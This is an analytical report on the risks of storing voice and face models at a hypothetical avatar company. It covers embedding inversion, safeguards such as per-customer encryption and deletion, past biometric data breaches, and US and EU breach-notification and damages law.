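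A thief may need only part of an embedding to reconstruct a face accurately. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) cites work by Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel that did so. Storing half of each embedding in one database and half in another therefore protects users less than a company might expect.

*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) counts an inversion as successful if a recogniser that was not used in the attack accepts the rebuilt face as the target. This is a good test, because a picture that merely exploits the quirks of one system would fail it. However, the cut-offs were only about 0.11 on a scale where identical faces score 1. The paper sets them where a recogniser wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person. A bank would normally be much stricter, so these success rates overstate the danger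 to a bank's face check. They also do not measure whether a relative would recognise the picture.

The same paper proposes protecting embeddings by removing the part that carries identity. This makes sense for software that sorts pictures by what they show, but not for an avatar company, whose product depends on that part.

Turning a voice embedding back into speech is already an ordinary product feature, as in ZONOS3-Mini. It is harder with embeddings made for recognition, because they were not designed for this. *Supervised and Unsupervised Alignments for Spoofing Behavioral Biometrics* (2024) describes an earlier attack that rebuilt speech from the stored templates of a speaker verification system.

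In *Scores Know Bob's Voice*, Hwang and colleagues tested an attacker who starts with even less, having no recording of the victim and no stolen embedding, only the match score that the system returns after each attempt. With 50 such scores, the attack succeeded up to 91.65% of the time. They concluded that earlier attacks of this kind had failed mainly because they lacked a good way to turn an embedding back into speech, and they trained a network to do this. They did not test a thief who already has the victim's real embedding, but such a thief could presumably skip the guessing.

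Storing embeddings instead of clips would protect what Parrotfield's customers said, because an embedding largely drops the words, but it would not protect their voices.

### What each safeguard stops

The cheapest safeguard is to collect less. A company that offers only instant clones has little reason to keep an hour of audio, since long recordings barely improve them. If its generator accepts embeddings, the company can also delete the clip after set-up, much as HeyGen deletes its verification measurements. Collecting less does not protect the model that remains. Without source recordings, the company also cannot rebuild its models on better technology, and without consent clips it may struggle to prove that the person agreed. Moving consent clips to offline storage would keep the proof and put it out of reach of an intruder on the live service.

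Identity documents belong in a separate system with separate log-ins, so that a thief who breaks into the avatar database gets faces and voices but not the matching passports. The separation helps little if one administrator's password opens both systems. Some companies leave the documents with a specialist supplier, which moves the risk to a business that is a more attractive target because it holds documents for many clients.

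Encrypting each customer's files with a separate key limits how much a single mistake can expose. The company then encrypts these keys with a master key that stays inside a separate key service. To generate speech, the server has the key service unlock one customer's key, decrypts that customer's model in memory, produces the audio and wipes the memory. A stolen backup or a storage folder left open by accident is then unreadable. Destroying a customer's key also makes every encrypted copy of that customer's files useless, including those in old backups.

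Encryption protects much less against an intruder who controls the generating server, because the company must decrypt a model to use it and the server is allowed to request keys at any time. The key service can still block a request to unlock 50,000 keys in one afternoon. The keys need better protection than the models and are even easier to steal, since all of Parrotfield's keys, at 32 bytes each, would take up only 1.6 megabytes.

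The safeguards that the CPPA says a company may consider include two technologies that could help protect models while they are in use. Trusted execution environments are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's administrator should not be able to read, and decrypting models only there would make them much harder to steal from memory. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted data, so the models would never need to be decrypted, but it is still far too slow for generating speech or video commercially. Splitting the keys among several parties makes unauthorised decryption harder, but the server still has a readable model in the end.

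A thief who can log in as the customer can use the model without stealing the file. Companies can require a second proof of identity at log-in, cap the amount of speech an account produces in a day, and bar support staff from generating anything. These limits stop bulk misuse and most careless or curious insiders, but not someone who needs only one sentence. They also do not stop the account holder, who may be an employer using a former employee's avatar, unless the depicted person can switch the model off. ElevenLabs keeps clones inside the account, but anyone who can generate ten seconds of a cloned voice can make a passable copy elsewhere, since ElevenLabs' own minimum for a new clone is ten seconds of audio.

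Logs of who opened which model and when do not stop intruders by themselves, but without them a company cannot tell an intruder from a busy customer, or know whom to warn after a theft. Because Parrotfield's voice embeddings take up so little space, its alarms should track how many people's models an account opens rather than how much data the account moves. The logs should be stored where the administrators they record cannot edit them, and they also need protection if they contain customers' scripts.

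A holder depends on other companies, typically a cloud host, an identity checker and perhaps a separate firm that runs the generating software. Checking these suppliers before signing, and again afterwards, identifies those with no access controls or no plan for a breach, but rarely covers the suppliers' own suppliers. Customers who want to check the holder itself mostly have to rely on certificates. ElevenLabs, HeyGen and Synthesia all advertise SOC 2 reports, in which an independent accountant tests a company's controls against criteria from the accountants' professional body. These reports are real evidence, but the company itself describes the controls to be tested, and it usually shows the full report only to business customers who agree to keep it confidential. Someone with a 20-dollar subscription cannot tell from the advertised badge whether the company encrypts voice models separately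 or which of its staff can use them.

Deleting unused models is the only safeguard here that works even against an intruder who controls the server, but it cannot recall copies that have already leaked. Illinois requires a company to destroy biometric data once the purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. Google sets the same three-year maximum for YouTube avatar recordings. HeyGen's European terms set no such limit for active avatars, so protection depends on how soon HeyGen treats an unused avatar as inactive.

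Automatic deletion could destroy the only copy for people who banked their voice before an illness and for families using a memorial service. Companies holding these models should warn the customer several times and return the recordings before deleting anything. The choice is easier for an ordinary avatar service. If a third of Parrotfield's customers have generated nothing for a year, deleting their models after a warning would protect more than 16,000 people from a later theft of those models.

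## What past breaches exposed

No company that sells voice clones or avatars appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its customers' finished models. The known breaches instead exposed recordings of people talking, recognition templates, and selfies and identity documents uploaded to prove identity. For a company like Parrotfield, most of these cases are analogies. The leaked recordings come closest, because a quick clone needs only a short clip.

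### Mercor

Mercor is a San Francisco startup that recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its software interviews applicants on video, so the company holds recordings of their faces and voices. At the start of April 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach to Fortune, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*.

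The attack began two suppliers away from Mercor. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), a group called TeamPCP exploited a flaw in Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua Security. The automated build process for LiteLLM, a free tool for connecting software to AI services, installed the tampered scanner, which let the attackers add malicious code to two versions of LiteLLM. Those versions were available for about 40 minutes, long enough for the code to spread and expose cloud keys and other credentials. CloudSEK, a security firm, estimated from its own reconstruction that the attack reached 2,500 organisations, but said that others still needed to verify the figure. A customer who had vetted LiteLLM carefully could still have been affected, because the original flaw was in a tool that LiteLLM relied on.

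Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter sent to affected experts on 25 June, is the most reliable account of what was stolen. An intruder had access to some of the company's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data. Each letter listed the data taken from its recipient, but the list is blank in the copy on file with the state of Massachusetts. In a separate website notice, quoted in Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, the company said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected. Neither notice gives the number of experts affected or mentions voices.

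The larger figures come from Lapsus$, an extortion gang that claimed to have the data. By 1 April the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks attacks, had recorded the gang's claim of about 4 terabytes, while The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported a claim of only "hundreds of gigabytes". The gang also published samples, including what looked like internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI. The videos are the best public evidence that the thieves got recordings of people's faces and voices, but they give little indication of how many people were affected. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the gang's claims.

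Hausfeld's *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by lawyers who are suing the company, breaks the 4 terabytes down into about 211 gigabytes of candidate records, 3 terabytes of video and identity documents, and 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data. The complaint takes these sizes from public reporting, so it repeats the gang's claim without confirming it.

The figure of 40,000 people comes from a lawsuit that Lisa Gill, a Hawaii resident, filed against Mercor on 1 April. She alleged that the breach exposed the data of more than 40,000 people, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*. Plaintiffs in another suit said only that the number was over 100, the trade publication HR Dive reported. That is probably not an estimate, since many class actions in US federal courts require at least 100 members. Mercor's phrase "very limited subset" could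 refer to 40,000 people, which is less than one per cent of five million, but it does not confirm that figure.

Both numbers then appeared in the headline of Oravys' *4TB of voice samples were just stolen from 40,000 AI contractors*. Oravys sells software that detects fake voices, and the post ends by offering breach victims a free check. The headline is wrong even if the gang told the truth, because nearly a quarter of the claimed data was source code and other internal data, and the rest included text records and identity documents. Oravys attributes the 40,000 to an index of the leaked samples, but Gill's complaint had already used the number. Oravys also dates Lapsus$'s listing of Mercor to 4 April, several days after news outlets had reported it, and gives a total for fraud losses in calendar year 2026, which has not ended.

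The post's description of the recordings is more plausible than its headline. Oravys says each contractor reportedly supplied two to five minutes of very clean speech. By Fortune's rule of thumb, a terabyte holds about 1,000 hours of video. If the gang had 3 terabytes of footage of 40,000 people, each person would appear for about four and a half minutes, which is more than ElevenLabs recommends for an instant clone. But identity documents take up part of the 3 terabytes, and nobody has verified that figure or the number of people.

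It is less clear whether the thieves also took biometric measurements. The lawsuits allege that Mercor held "facial biometric data", and Biometric Update's *AI company's breached biometrics, ID document images make deepfake fraud easier* describes the breach as appearing to include face and voice biometrics. Either phrase could mean stored templates or just the interview videos. Nothing public suggests that Mercor had made voice models of its contractors.

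Meta paused its work with Mercor and later ended it. OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Mercor offered affected experts two years of credit monitoring, which can detect fraudulent loans but not phone calls that imitate a victim's voice.

By 23 April Mercor faced at least seven class actions, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited in the PYMNTS article *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. The plaintiffs' claims include negligence, breach of implied contract and violations of consumer law. Some also object to how Mercor monitored contractors and used their interviews to train AI. Mercor disputes the claims, calling them speculative. No court appears to have ruled on the breach suits yet.

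Many of these disputes may never reach a public trial. ClaimsHero, a firm that signs up claimants, says that Mercor's agreement with its workers requires arbitration, a private hearing in place of a court case. The firm is organising a mass arbitration. Mercor has already asked a Texas judge to send a separate suit over workers' employment status to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the breach claims also go to arbitration, the public may never learn how many voices the stolen files contained.

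### Recordings left open online

In September 2025 the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler reported finding 1,605,345 audio files online with no password or encryption. They were phone calls and voicemails from gym members between 2020 and 2025, and the storage belonged to Hello Gym, a Minnesota company that handles communications for gyms.

The headline of eSecurity Planet's *1.6 Million Voices Stolen* (2025) overstates the exposure in two ways. The 1.6 million figure is the number of recordings, and a member who called five times could account for five of them. Fowler also showed that anyone could have downloaded the files, but not that a criminal did. The article quotes no response from Hello Gym.

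The content of the calls may have been more dangerous than the sound of the callers' voices. Callers left their names, phone numbers and reasons for ringing. In one recording, a gym manager gave an alarm company the password to have the alarms switched off for a test. A thief could use that password without cloning the manager's voice, though a clone would make the call more convincing.

In a second, larger case, researchers at Cybernews, a security news site, reported in March 2026 that they had found an open storage folder linked to Abceed, a Japanese app for learning English with about 5 million users. The folder held more than 46 million files, nearly 10 terabytes, most of them recordings of users practising their English. According to *Millions of leaked voice recordings raise new AI fraud risks* (2026), the cloud storage was misconfigured. Cybernews told the company, and access was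 later closed. Abceed had made no public statement when the first reports came out.

The files average a little over 200 kilobytes, probably well under a minute of compressed speech each. With about nine files per user, many learners would have left enough audio for an instant voice clone. A thief would still need to know whose voice was whose. If the files carried no names, ordinary speaker recognition could group them by speaker, but the voices would still be anonymous.

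Encrypting each customer's files with a separate key would have protected the folders at Hello Gym and Abceed. It would have helped less at Mercor, where malicious code stole credentials, unless those credentials gave no access to the keys. Parrotfield could make the same mistake with its reference clips that Hello Gym and Abceed made.

### Templates and identity checks

The best-known exposure of recognition templates came in August 2019, when researchers working with vpnMentor, a privacy website, found an open database belonging to BioStar 2. The South Korean company Suprema makes this system, which controls doors with fingerprints and faces. The researchers counted 27.8 million records, including the fingerprints of more than a million people, face recognition data and unencrypted passwords. Suprema closed the database, and later said that far fewer people were affected and that it had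 seen no sign that anyone but the researchers had downloaded the data.

The researchers who found the BioStar 2 breach could change records as well as read them, for instance by adding their own fingerprint to somebody else's account. An intruder with the same access at an avatar company could attach a new log-in to a customer's model or replace the consent clip that proves who agreed to it, and a security plan that considers only theft would miss this. BioStar 2 is otherwise a weak precedent for cloned voices, since a fingerprint template can't be used to generate speech.

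More recently, images of faces have leaked from identity and age checks. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders had reached a supplier's customer-support system and might have seen the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to dispute an age decision. The intruders claimed to have more than two million images, a figure Discord rejected. Extortionists benefit from large numbers, so the Lapsus$ figures for Mercor should also be treated with caution.

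A few months earlier, Tea, an American app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, had confirmed the theft of about 72,000 images from an old storage system. Around 13,000 were selfies and identity documents that women had sent to verify their accounts. The app's privacy policy had promised to delete the selfies after the check. When an avatar company says it deletes verification data within minutes, its customers have no better way of checking that than Tea's users had.

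The latest case involves Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses and stored images of driver's licences that Uber drivers had uploaded to prove their identity. A former driver, Michal Komorski, sued it on 17 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026), he alleges that an intruder used compromised credentials to reach the images and the information extracted from them, and that the safeguards did not suit such sensitive data. Fireworks had reported on 6 October that it had found unauthorised use of internal credentials, and that the intruder had reached secret keys tied to some customers' accounts. Nobody has published a full count of the drivers affected.

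Lawyers have also filed several class actions against IDScan over a breach of driver's licence information (Muncaster, 2026, *Multiple Class Action Lawsuits Filed Against IDScan*). Most of the people affected never chose the company that lost their documents. Parrotfield's customers would be in the same position if it sent their consent footage to an outside identity checker or ran its generator on another firm's servers.

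Licence photos are small and often poor, but avatar software can now start from a single photograph. An impostor could use a leaked licence to make a crude face model, and would also have the name, address and date of birth needed to impersonate the person.

### Why no stolen clones have come to light

One possible explanation is that cloning companies have protected their models well. Another is that the industry is young, and few of its companies are as large or as attractive to extortionists as Mercor was. Thieves who want money may prefer passwords and bank details, which they can sell immediately, to embeddings, which work only with the right generator. A company may also not know about a theft, because the theft of files as small as voice embeddings is easy to miss. Even a company that noticed might stay silent where the law does not require it to report the loss of embeddings.

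The usual causes of the known breaches were open storage folders, stolen credentials and weak points in suppliers' systems. Cloning companies use the same cloud services and open-source tools as everyone else, so they are exposed to the same problems. Breaches of recordings and licences do not show how often thieves would look for voice models or how well they could use them. A leak of model weights for individual people has no close precedent.

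### Whether thieves have used stolen voices

Criminals use cloned voices, but there is much less evidence that they get them from breaches. In 2024 a Hong Kong finance worker at the engineering firm Arup sent about 25 million dollars to criminals after a video call with fake colleagues. Oravys says that the fakes were made from public footage. eSecurity Planet describes a Florida woman who lost 15,000 dollars in 2025 to scammers who had cloned her daughter's voice from social media videos. Both accounts appear in articles that warn about breaches, although neither fraud required one.

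None of the breaches above has led to a publicly documented case of voice fraud. Mercor said it had no evidence that anyone had used its stolen data fraudulently, and Bot Mutiny found no report of misuse when it first covered the Uber licences. Soon after the Mercor breach, Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, predicted attacks "in the coming weeks and months", but none has been publicly reported in the eight months since.

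A company's statement that it has "no evidence" of misuse is weak reassurance, because fraud with a cloned voice would be very hard to trace. A person who gets a call in a relative's voice cannot tell whether the clone came from a holiday video or a stolen interview, and usually has no recording of the call. The relative may never hear about it. In the Mercor case, a fraudster could also have used the social security numbers and bank details that, according to the lawsuits, were in the files, and an investigator would have no reason to look for a cloned voice as well. The statement also depends on how hard the company looked, and few companies have any way to look for fake phone calls.

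Two kinds of study could show whether leaked voice data is used for fraud. A cloning company could add a few invented customers to its database, each with an artificial voice used nowhere else, so that a bank that later heard one of those voices would know where it came from. Researchers could also compare rates of impersonation fraud among affected contractors with rates among similar people whose data did not leak. Neither kind of study appears to exist for any of these breaches.

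Stolen face images have a clearer record of misuse, though not in fraud. After the Tea breach, users of the forum 4chan shared the women's pictures, and somebody built a website where visitors could rate their faces. Humiliating someone this way takes no skill or cloning software. If thieves published a library of working avatars, anyone who wanted to harass the people in it could make them appear to say or do anything.

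### Voices that are already public

The documented frauds support the objection that a leak adds little when a person's voice or face is already online. Arup's executives had appeared in public footage, and the daughter in Florida had posted videos of herself.

How much a stolen recording adds to the risk for other people depends on the crime. A scammer who wants to call a mother in her daughter's voice needs to know who the mother is and how to reach her. Social media often reveal the daughter's voice and who her mother is, and sometimes the mother's phone number, so a public profile can be more useful for this scam than Parrotfield's database, which contains no information about relatives.

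Fraud against a bank or an employer is different because the caller has to pass as one particular person and answer questions about them. Oravys says that several American and British banks still accept a matching voice as one of two checks, and that the answer to the other may be in the same stolen files. Public videos seldom include details such as a passport number, but a thief with a Mercor contractor's interview, identity document and bank details would have nearly everything needed for such a call, if the files held what the lawsuits allege.

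Private recordings also contain things that nobody would publish, such as the gym manager's alarm password. An Abceed learner who practised English alone had not chosen to make those recordings public, and neither had a gym member who left a voicemail about a cancelled class. A company cannot easily tell which customers have published recordings of themselves, so it has to protect every model as if the customer had published none.

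## What the company owes after a breach

Suppose an intruder copies everything Parrotfield stores about its 50,000 customers, from voice embeddings to passport scans. The company would have to warn many of them within days or weeks. Whether it would also owe them money depends mostly on where they live and how careless it had been.

### Warnings in Europe

The GDPR's notification rules, like its security rule, cover all personal data, biometric or not. Article 33 requires a company to report a breach to the national regulator, where feasible within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. If the risk is high, Article 34 requires the company to tell the affected people too, without undue delay. It must explain in plain language what happened, what the likely consequences are and what it is doing about them.

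A company can skip the personal warnings if the intruder cannot read the files, for instance because they are encrypted, or if the company has since taken steps that remove the high risk. The second exception suits passwords, which a company can reset overnight, but it cannot reset a stolen voice.

When an employer orders avatars of its staff, the employer may be the one that decides how and why to use the data. Parrotfield would then have to tell the employer of the breach, and the employer would have to warn the staff.

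The European Commission wants to relax the rule on reporting breaches to regulators. According to a summary of its proposal on Mondaq, companies would report only breaches likely to cause a high risk. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* gives the new deadline as 96 hours. Parliament was still working on the proposal in the summer of 2026. The theft of usable voice models with names attached would surely meet the higher threshold. A smaller leak, such as one of embeddings without names, might not, and the regulator would then be unable to check the company's judgement.

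### Warnings in the United States

Every American state has a breach notification law, but most cover only a short list of data. Dempsey, in *IAPP updates its US state breach notice resource*, traces this to the laws' original purpose of alerting people to identity theft and financial fraud. A typical law applies when someone takes a person's name together with a listed item, such as a Social Security number.

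States have been slow to add biometric data to their breach notification laws. Hamilton (2025) counted 13 that had done so by 2018, and Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026) counts 22. Even in those states a voice model may not qualify, because many of the laws cover only data used to check who someone is. In Illinois, biometric data count only if the company that owns or licenses them uses them to authenticate an individual (Illinois General Assembly, *815 ILCS 530/5*). California's wording is similar but does not specify who must do the authenticating (GovBuddy, *SB 446*, 2025). New York's law names voice prints (Proteus Cyber), and North Carolina's simply lists "biometric data" (RadarFirst, *Privacy Regulatory Trends*).

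The third column below is an inference from the wording, for a voice model that a company uses only to generate speech.

| State | Biometric data that trigger a warning | Would a voice model count? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Data the company uses to authenticate someone | Probably not | No fixed number of days |
| California | Data used to authenticate a specific person | Doubtful | 30 days |
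| New York | Data, including voice prints, used to authenticate someone or ascertain their identity | Doubtful | 30 days |
| North Carolina | "Biometric data" | Arguably yes | No fixed number of days |
| Texas | None | No | 60 days |

In Illinois, the same embedding is probably biometric under BIPA but probably not under the notification law, so a customer could have a right to sue over a theft that the company had no duty to disclose.

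Parrotfield would have to write to most of its American customers anyway, because the intruder also took their driver's licences and passports. But California requires the letter to list the types of "personal information" taken, and its definition of that term leaves out most voice models. A letter that listed the licence but not the voice model might comply with the notification law and still mislead the customer, which the FTC could treat as deception under section 5.

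About 30 of the laws also excuse a company from giving notice if it finds harm unlikely, according to Dempsey, and some count only financial harm. Florida's test is identity theft or other financial harm, and Arizona's is substantial economic loss. Under such a test, a company could decide that a stolen avatar was more likely to humiliate someone than to cost them money, and not notify them. California, Illinois and Texas have no harm test.

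All the laws exempt encrypted data unless the intruder also got the key. This gives Parrotfield a strong financial reason to encrypt each customer's files separately. The exemption would cover a stolen backup, but not models copied from the generating server after decryption. The Illinois definition covers a name together with a listed item when *either* is unencrypted, so on a literal reading a company must also encrypt its customer list to qualify for the exemption.

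California's 30-day notification deadline runs from the discovery of the breach, but a company may take longer if it needs the time to determine the breach's scope. That exception can allow a long delay. Mercor's letters to its experts are dated about twelve weeks after it confirmed its breach. If a company has no contact details for some of the people affected, California lets it give notice by emailing those it can reach, posting on its website for 30 days and informing the main media in the state. Someone whose voice or face was cloned by an impostor is likely to get no warning beyond the website notice and media coverage, and would have to realise that it applied to them.

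### Damages in Illinois

BIPA offers the largest fixed payments. Under Illinois statute *740 ILCS 14/20*, a person can recover $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or their actual losses if higher. The company may also have to pay the person's legal fees, and a judge can order it to change its practices.

Employers once faced potentially enormous damages because of the words "each violation." In 2023, in a case about fingerprint scans at the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a separate violation. The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting recovery. A person can now recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data by the same method, and only once when it repeatedly discloses the data to the same recipient.

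Courts then had to decide whether the limit on damages applied to lawsuits already under way. On 1 April 2026, the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, held in Clay v. Union Pacific that it did (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). In a passage quoted by Jackson Lewis, the court reasoned that the amendment changes the damages available, not the standards of liability. Illinois state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of Illinois law.

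The new limit covers collection and disclosure but does not mention the duty of security in section 15(e). A customer could therefore argue that Parrotfield broke that duty twice, once for the voice embedding and once for the face geometry, though a judge would not have to award both sums. Vedder's *BIPA Bellwether* (2026) points out that the Clay decision also supports the view that BIPA's fixed damages are discretionary.

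### Whether a theft is a disclosure

Section 15(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* forbids a company to disclose or "otherwise disseminate" biometric data without consent, with a few exceptions. No court appears to have decided whether a company whose database is stolen has disclosed the data in it.

Customers can point to the next subsection, quoted by Justia, which requires companies to "protect from disclosure" the data they hold. A company doesn't need to protect data from disclosures it chooses to make, so "disclosure" there must include theft, and it should mean the same thing in both subsections.

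The company can reply that section 15(d) covers only disclosures the company makes itself. Apart from consent, the exceptions are for a financial transaction the person requested, a legal requirement, and a warrant or subpoena, and in all of them the company knowingly hands over the data. California's breach statute, reproduced by FindLaw, lists "theft, or disclosure" as separate events. That is weak evidence about Illinois, since drafters often use overlapping words. But the company has the better argument on the text, because if every theft were a disclosure, the separate duty of security would add little.

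A customer who convinced a court that a breach counts as a disclosure under BIPA would still have to prove at least negligence to collect the law's fixed sums, just as in a claim over poor security. Winning that argument could bring two payments instead of one, for the disclosure and for the poor security, which would double the sums to $2,000 or $10,000 a person.

A company that gives models to a supplier is in a weaker position because it chose to share them. The supplier may be liable too. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let restaurant workers pursue a disclosure claim against NCR, which supplied the system they used to clock in, and held that BIPA's requirements apply to outside vendors. Parrotfield's cloud host could face the same argument.

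### Proving harm

In most American lawsuits over stolen data, the hardest step is showing that the theft has already hurt someone. Federal courts require a concrete injury. In TransUnion v. Ramirez (2021), the US Supreme Court refused damages to people wrongly listed as possible terrorists in their credit files, because the company had not sent those files to a lender.

The Illinois Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in Petta v. Christie in January 2025. A clinic had told Petta that an intruder had entered an email account that might have held her social security number and insurance details (Inside Class Actions, 2025). Somebody later used her phone number and city in a loan application. The court held that a higher risk of future harm was not enough to sue for damages, and that the loan application was not fairly traceable to the clinic because it used only publicly available information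 (Hinshaw, *Petta v. Christie Bus. Holdings Co., P.C*, 2025).

This reasoning would be hard on victims of voice theft, because fraud with a cloned voice is difficult to trace to its source. If Anna has ever posted a video of herself, the company can argue, as in Petta, that the criminal needed only public material.

BIPA removes this obstacle. In a 2019 case against the Six Flags theme parks, the Illinois Supreme Court decided that a person can sue over a violation of the act without proving any further harm, as Moore & Van Allen's *Illinois Supreme Court Rules on Biometric Privacy Case* reports. So if Anna lives in Illinois, whether her embedding counts as biometric determines whether she can claim $1,000 now or must wait for a fraud that she can trace.

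### Damages in California and Europe

California also lets victims sue without proving a loss if the stolen data were unencrypted and the company's unreasonable security led to the theft. Damages currently range from $107 to $799 per person per incident (Cole and Ocampo, 2025, *Key updates to CCPA fines and penalties for 2025*), and the state will adjust the range for inflation in January 2027. When setting the amount, the court can consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and how much money the company has. Customers must give the company 30 days' notice before seeking these damages, but the company cannot avoid them by improving its security after the breach.

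The definition that governs the right to sue, in Justia's *2023 California Code* (2023), has the same authentication test as the notification law. Parrotfield's Californian customers would therefore do better to base their claim on the stolen passports and licences than on their voices. Starting a claim is fairly easy. Severson & Werson describes a federal judge who let a case proceed although the plaintiff had identified no specific security failing.

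Under Article 82 of the GDPR, anyone who suffers damage from an infringement can claim compensation, including for distress. In its 2023 ruling on the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's highest court accepted that fear of future misuse can count as damage if the person shows that the fear is well founded. The company avoids liability only if it proves that it was in no way responsible. Payments tend to be small. In 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook.

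Regulators can also impose fines. The maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the GDPR's general principle of security in Article 5, and €10 million or 2% for violating Article 32 or notifying late. Fines have to be proportionate, and the EU's highest court requires proof that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

### Parrotfield's bill

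The table assumes that every affected customer joins in and receives one payment.

| Claim | Calculation | Total | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, lower sum | 4,000 × $1,000 | $4 million | The models are biometric; Parrotfield was negligent |
| Illinois, higher sum | 4,000 × $5,000 | $20 million | The models are biometric; Parrotfield was reckless or acted on purpose |
| California, minimum | 6,000 × $107 | $642,000 | The CCPA applies; unreasonable security led to the theft of covered data |
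| California, maximum | 6,000 × $799 | $4,794,000 | The same, with serious misconduct likely to push the sum up |
| EU compensation | 10,000 × €100 (the German figure) | €1 million | An infringement and real damage; Parrotfield must disprove its responsibility |
| EU fine | Legal maximum | €20 million, or 4% of turnover if higher | Negligence or intent |

Every row depends on fault in some form. If an intruder defeated good security, Parrotfield might owe nothing except the warnings. For EU compensation, though, the company has to produce the evidence, so its records of tests and access controls could decide the case.

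The company's size also matters. If every customer paid $20 a month, Parrotfield's revenue would be $12 million a year, which is below the CCPA's revenue threshold, so its Californian customers would lose their fixed payments. But the higher Illinois sum would exceed a year's revenue. The table leaves out the 30,000 customers elsewhere because few of them could claim a fixed sum. Most would have to prove an actual loss and trace it to the breach.

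### What 23andMe's customers received

The 2023 breach at 23andMe, a DNA testing company, is the best precedent for what victims actually get. The stolen data concerned ancestry and health rather than voices or faces, but DNA, like a voice, cannot be replaced.

Between April and September 2023, a hacker tried passwords stolen from other websites on 23andMe accounts. The hacker then used features for sharing information with relatives to reach the data of many customers whose own passwords were safe. Insurance Journal's *Claimants of 23andMe Data Breach to Get $46.75M in Settlement Deal* (2026) reports that the breach exposed 5.5 million profiles through one such feature and information on another 1.4 million customers through a second, together nearly half of the company's 14.1 million customers.

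In June 2025 the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, fined 23andMe £2.31 million. *23andMe fined £2.31 million for failing to protect UK users' genetic data* (2025) reports 155,592 affected UK residents, so the fine came to about £15 per person, though the money does not go to them. The UK maximum is £17.5 million or 4% of turnover. If a European regulator fined Parrotfield at the same rate per person, the fine would be about £150,000, a tiny fraction of the maximum in the table.

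23andMe filed for bankruptcy three months before the fine. Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, acknowledged doubts about fining a bankrupt company but thought the penalty might still matter, because the founder's nonprofit was taking over the business with binding privacy commitments. But the nonprofit may not have to pay the fine, because the ICO's *Penalty Notice* is addressed to 23andMe and its holding company, and a buyer of assets does not automatically take on the seller's debts.

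Bankruptcy also turned the victims' lawsuits into claims on a limited fund. People filed more than 250,000 claims, most of them about the breach, with a total nominal value above $51 trillion, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Nets Approval of Data Breach Settlements in Bankruptcy*. The court let the company strike about 157,000 of them as potentially fraudulent. Lawyers for both sides preferred a settlement to years of litigation over whether the victims could sue as a group.

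23andMe's American settlement came to $46.75 million for about 6.4 million people, or about $7.30 each before lawyers' fees. Quartz (2026) reports that the bankruptcy judge cleared the last $32.46 million for payment in July 2026. Those who filed claims get more than $7.30 because most people did not file. Payments range from $50 to $10,000, with the largest reserved for extraordinary losses such as identity fraud or the cost of mental health treatment. When the fund's maximum was still $50 million, Claim Depot's *23andMe $50 Million Data Breach Class Action Settlement* listed $12.5 million for lawyers' fees and up to $8.3 million for extraordinary losses. More than 300,000 Canadians shared a separate $3.25 million.

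California sued 23andMe, which was bankrupt, in May 2026 for civil fines. The bankruptcy administrator asked the judge to block the suit, and the judge had not ruled by early July, according to *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (Stempel, 2026). The state's attorney general argued that Congress never meant bankruptcy courts to become "a haven for wrongdoers".

23andMe could pay its customers something because a buyer bought its business for $305 million. A failed avatar company might not find such a buyer, and then a judgment for $1,000 a person would be worth very little.

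### What would help someone whose voice was taken

Companies usually offer breach victims credit monitoring, as Mercor did. This monitoring detects new loans, so it would miss a caller who passes the voice check at Anna's bank and empties an existing account. It also usually ends after a year or two, while her voice will remain recognisable for decades. California requires companies to offer 12 months of identity theft services after certain breaches, but only if the breach exposed social security numbers or official identity numbers, so a stolen voice model alone does not trigger the duty.

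The 23andMe settlement included genetic monitoring, a service meant to match the type of data exposed. A comparable service for voices would have to listen to private phone calls, which nobody could offer. A company could search public websites for fake videos, but that would help more with humiliation than with fraud.

Anna would get more from a precise and early warning. If the company tells her that the thief has her voice model, she can ask her bank to turn off voice recognition and agree a password with her family. California's law lets companies include advice in the notice on how to tell other organisations to stop relying on the same kind of biometric data, but doesn't require it. Making that advice compulsory, and extending it to data that can imitate a voice, would cost companies almost nothing. The company could also give her a signed statement of what was stolen and when. If the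 thief uses her voice to approve a transfer, her bank will tend to blame her, and she could use the statement as evidence to dispute this.

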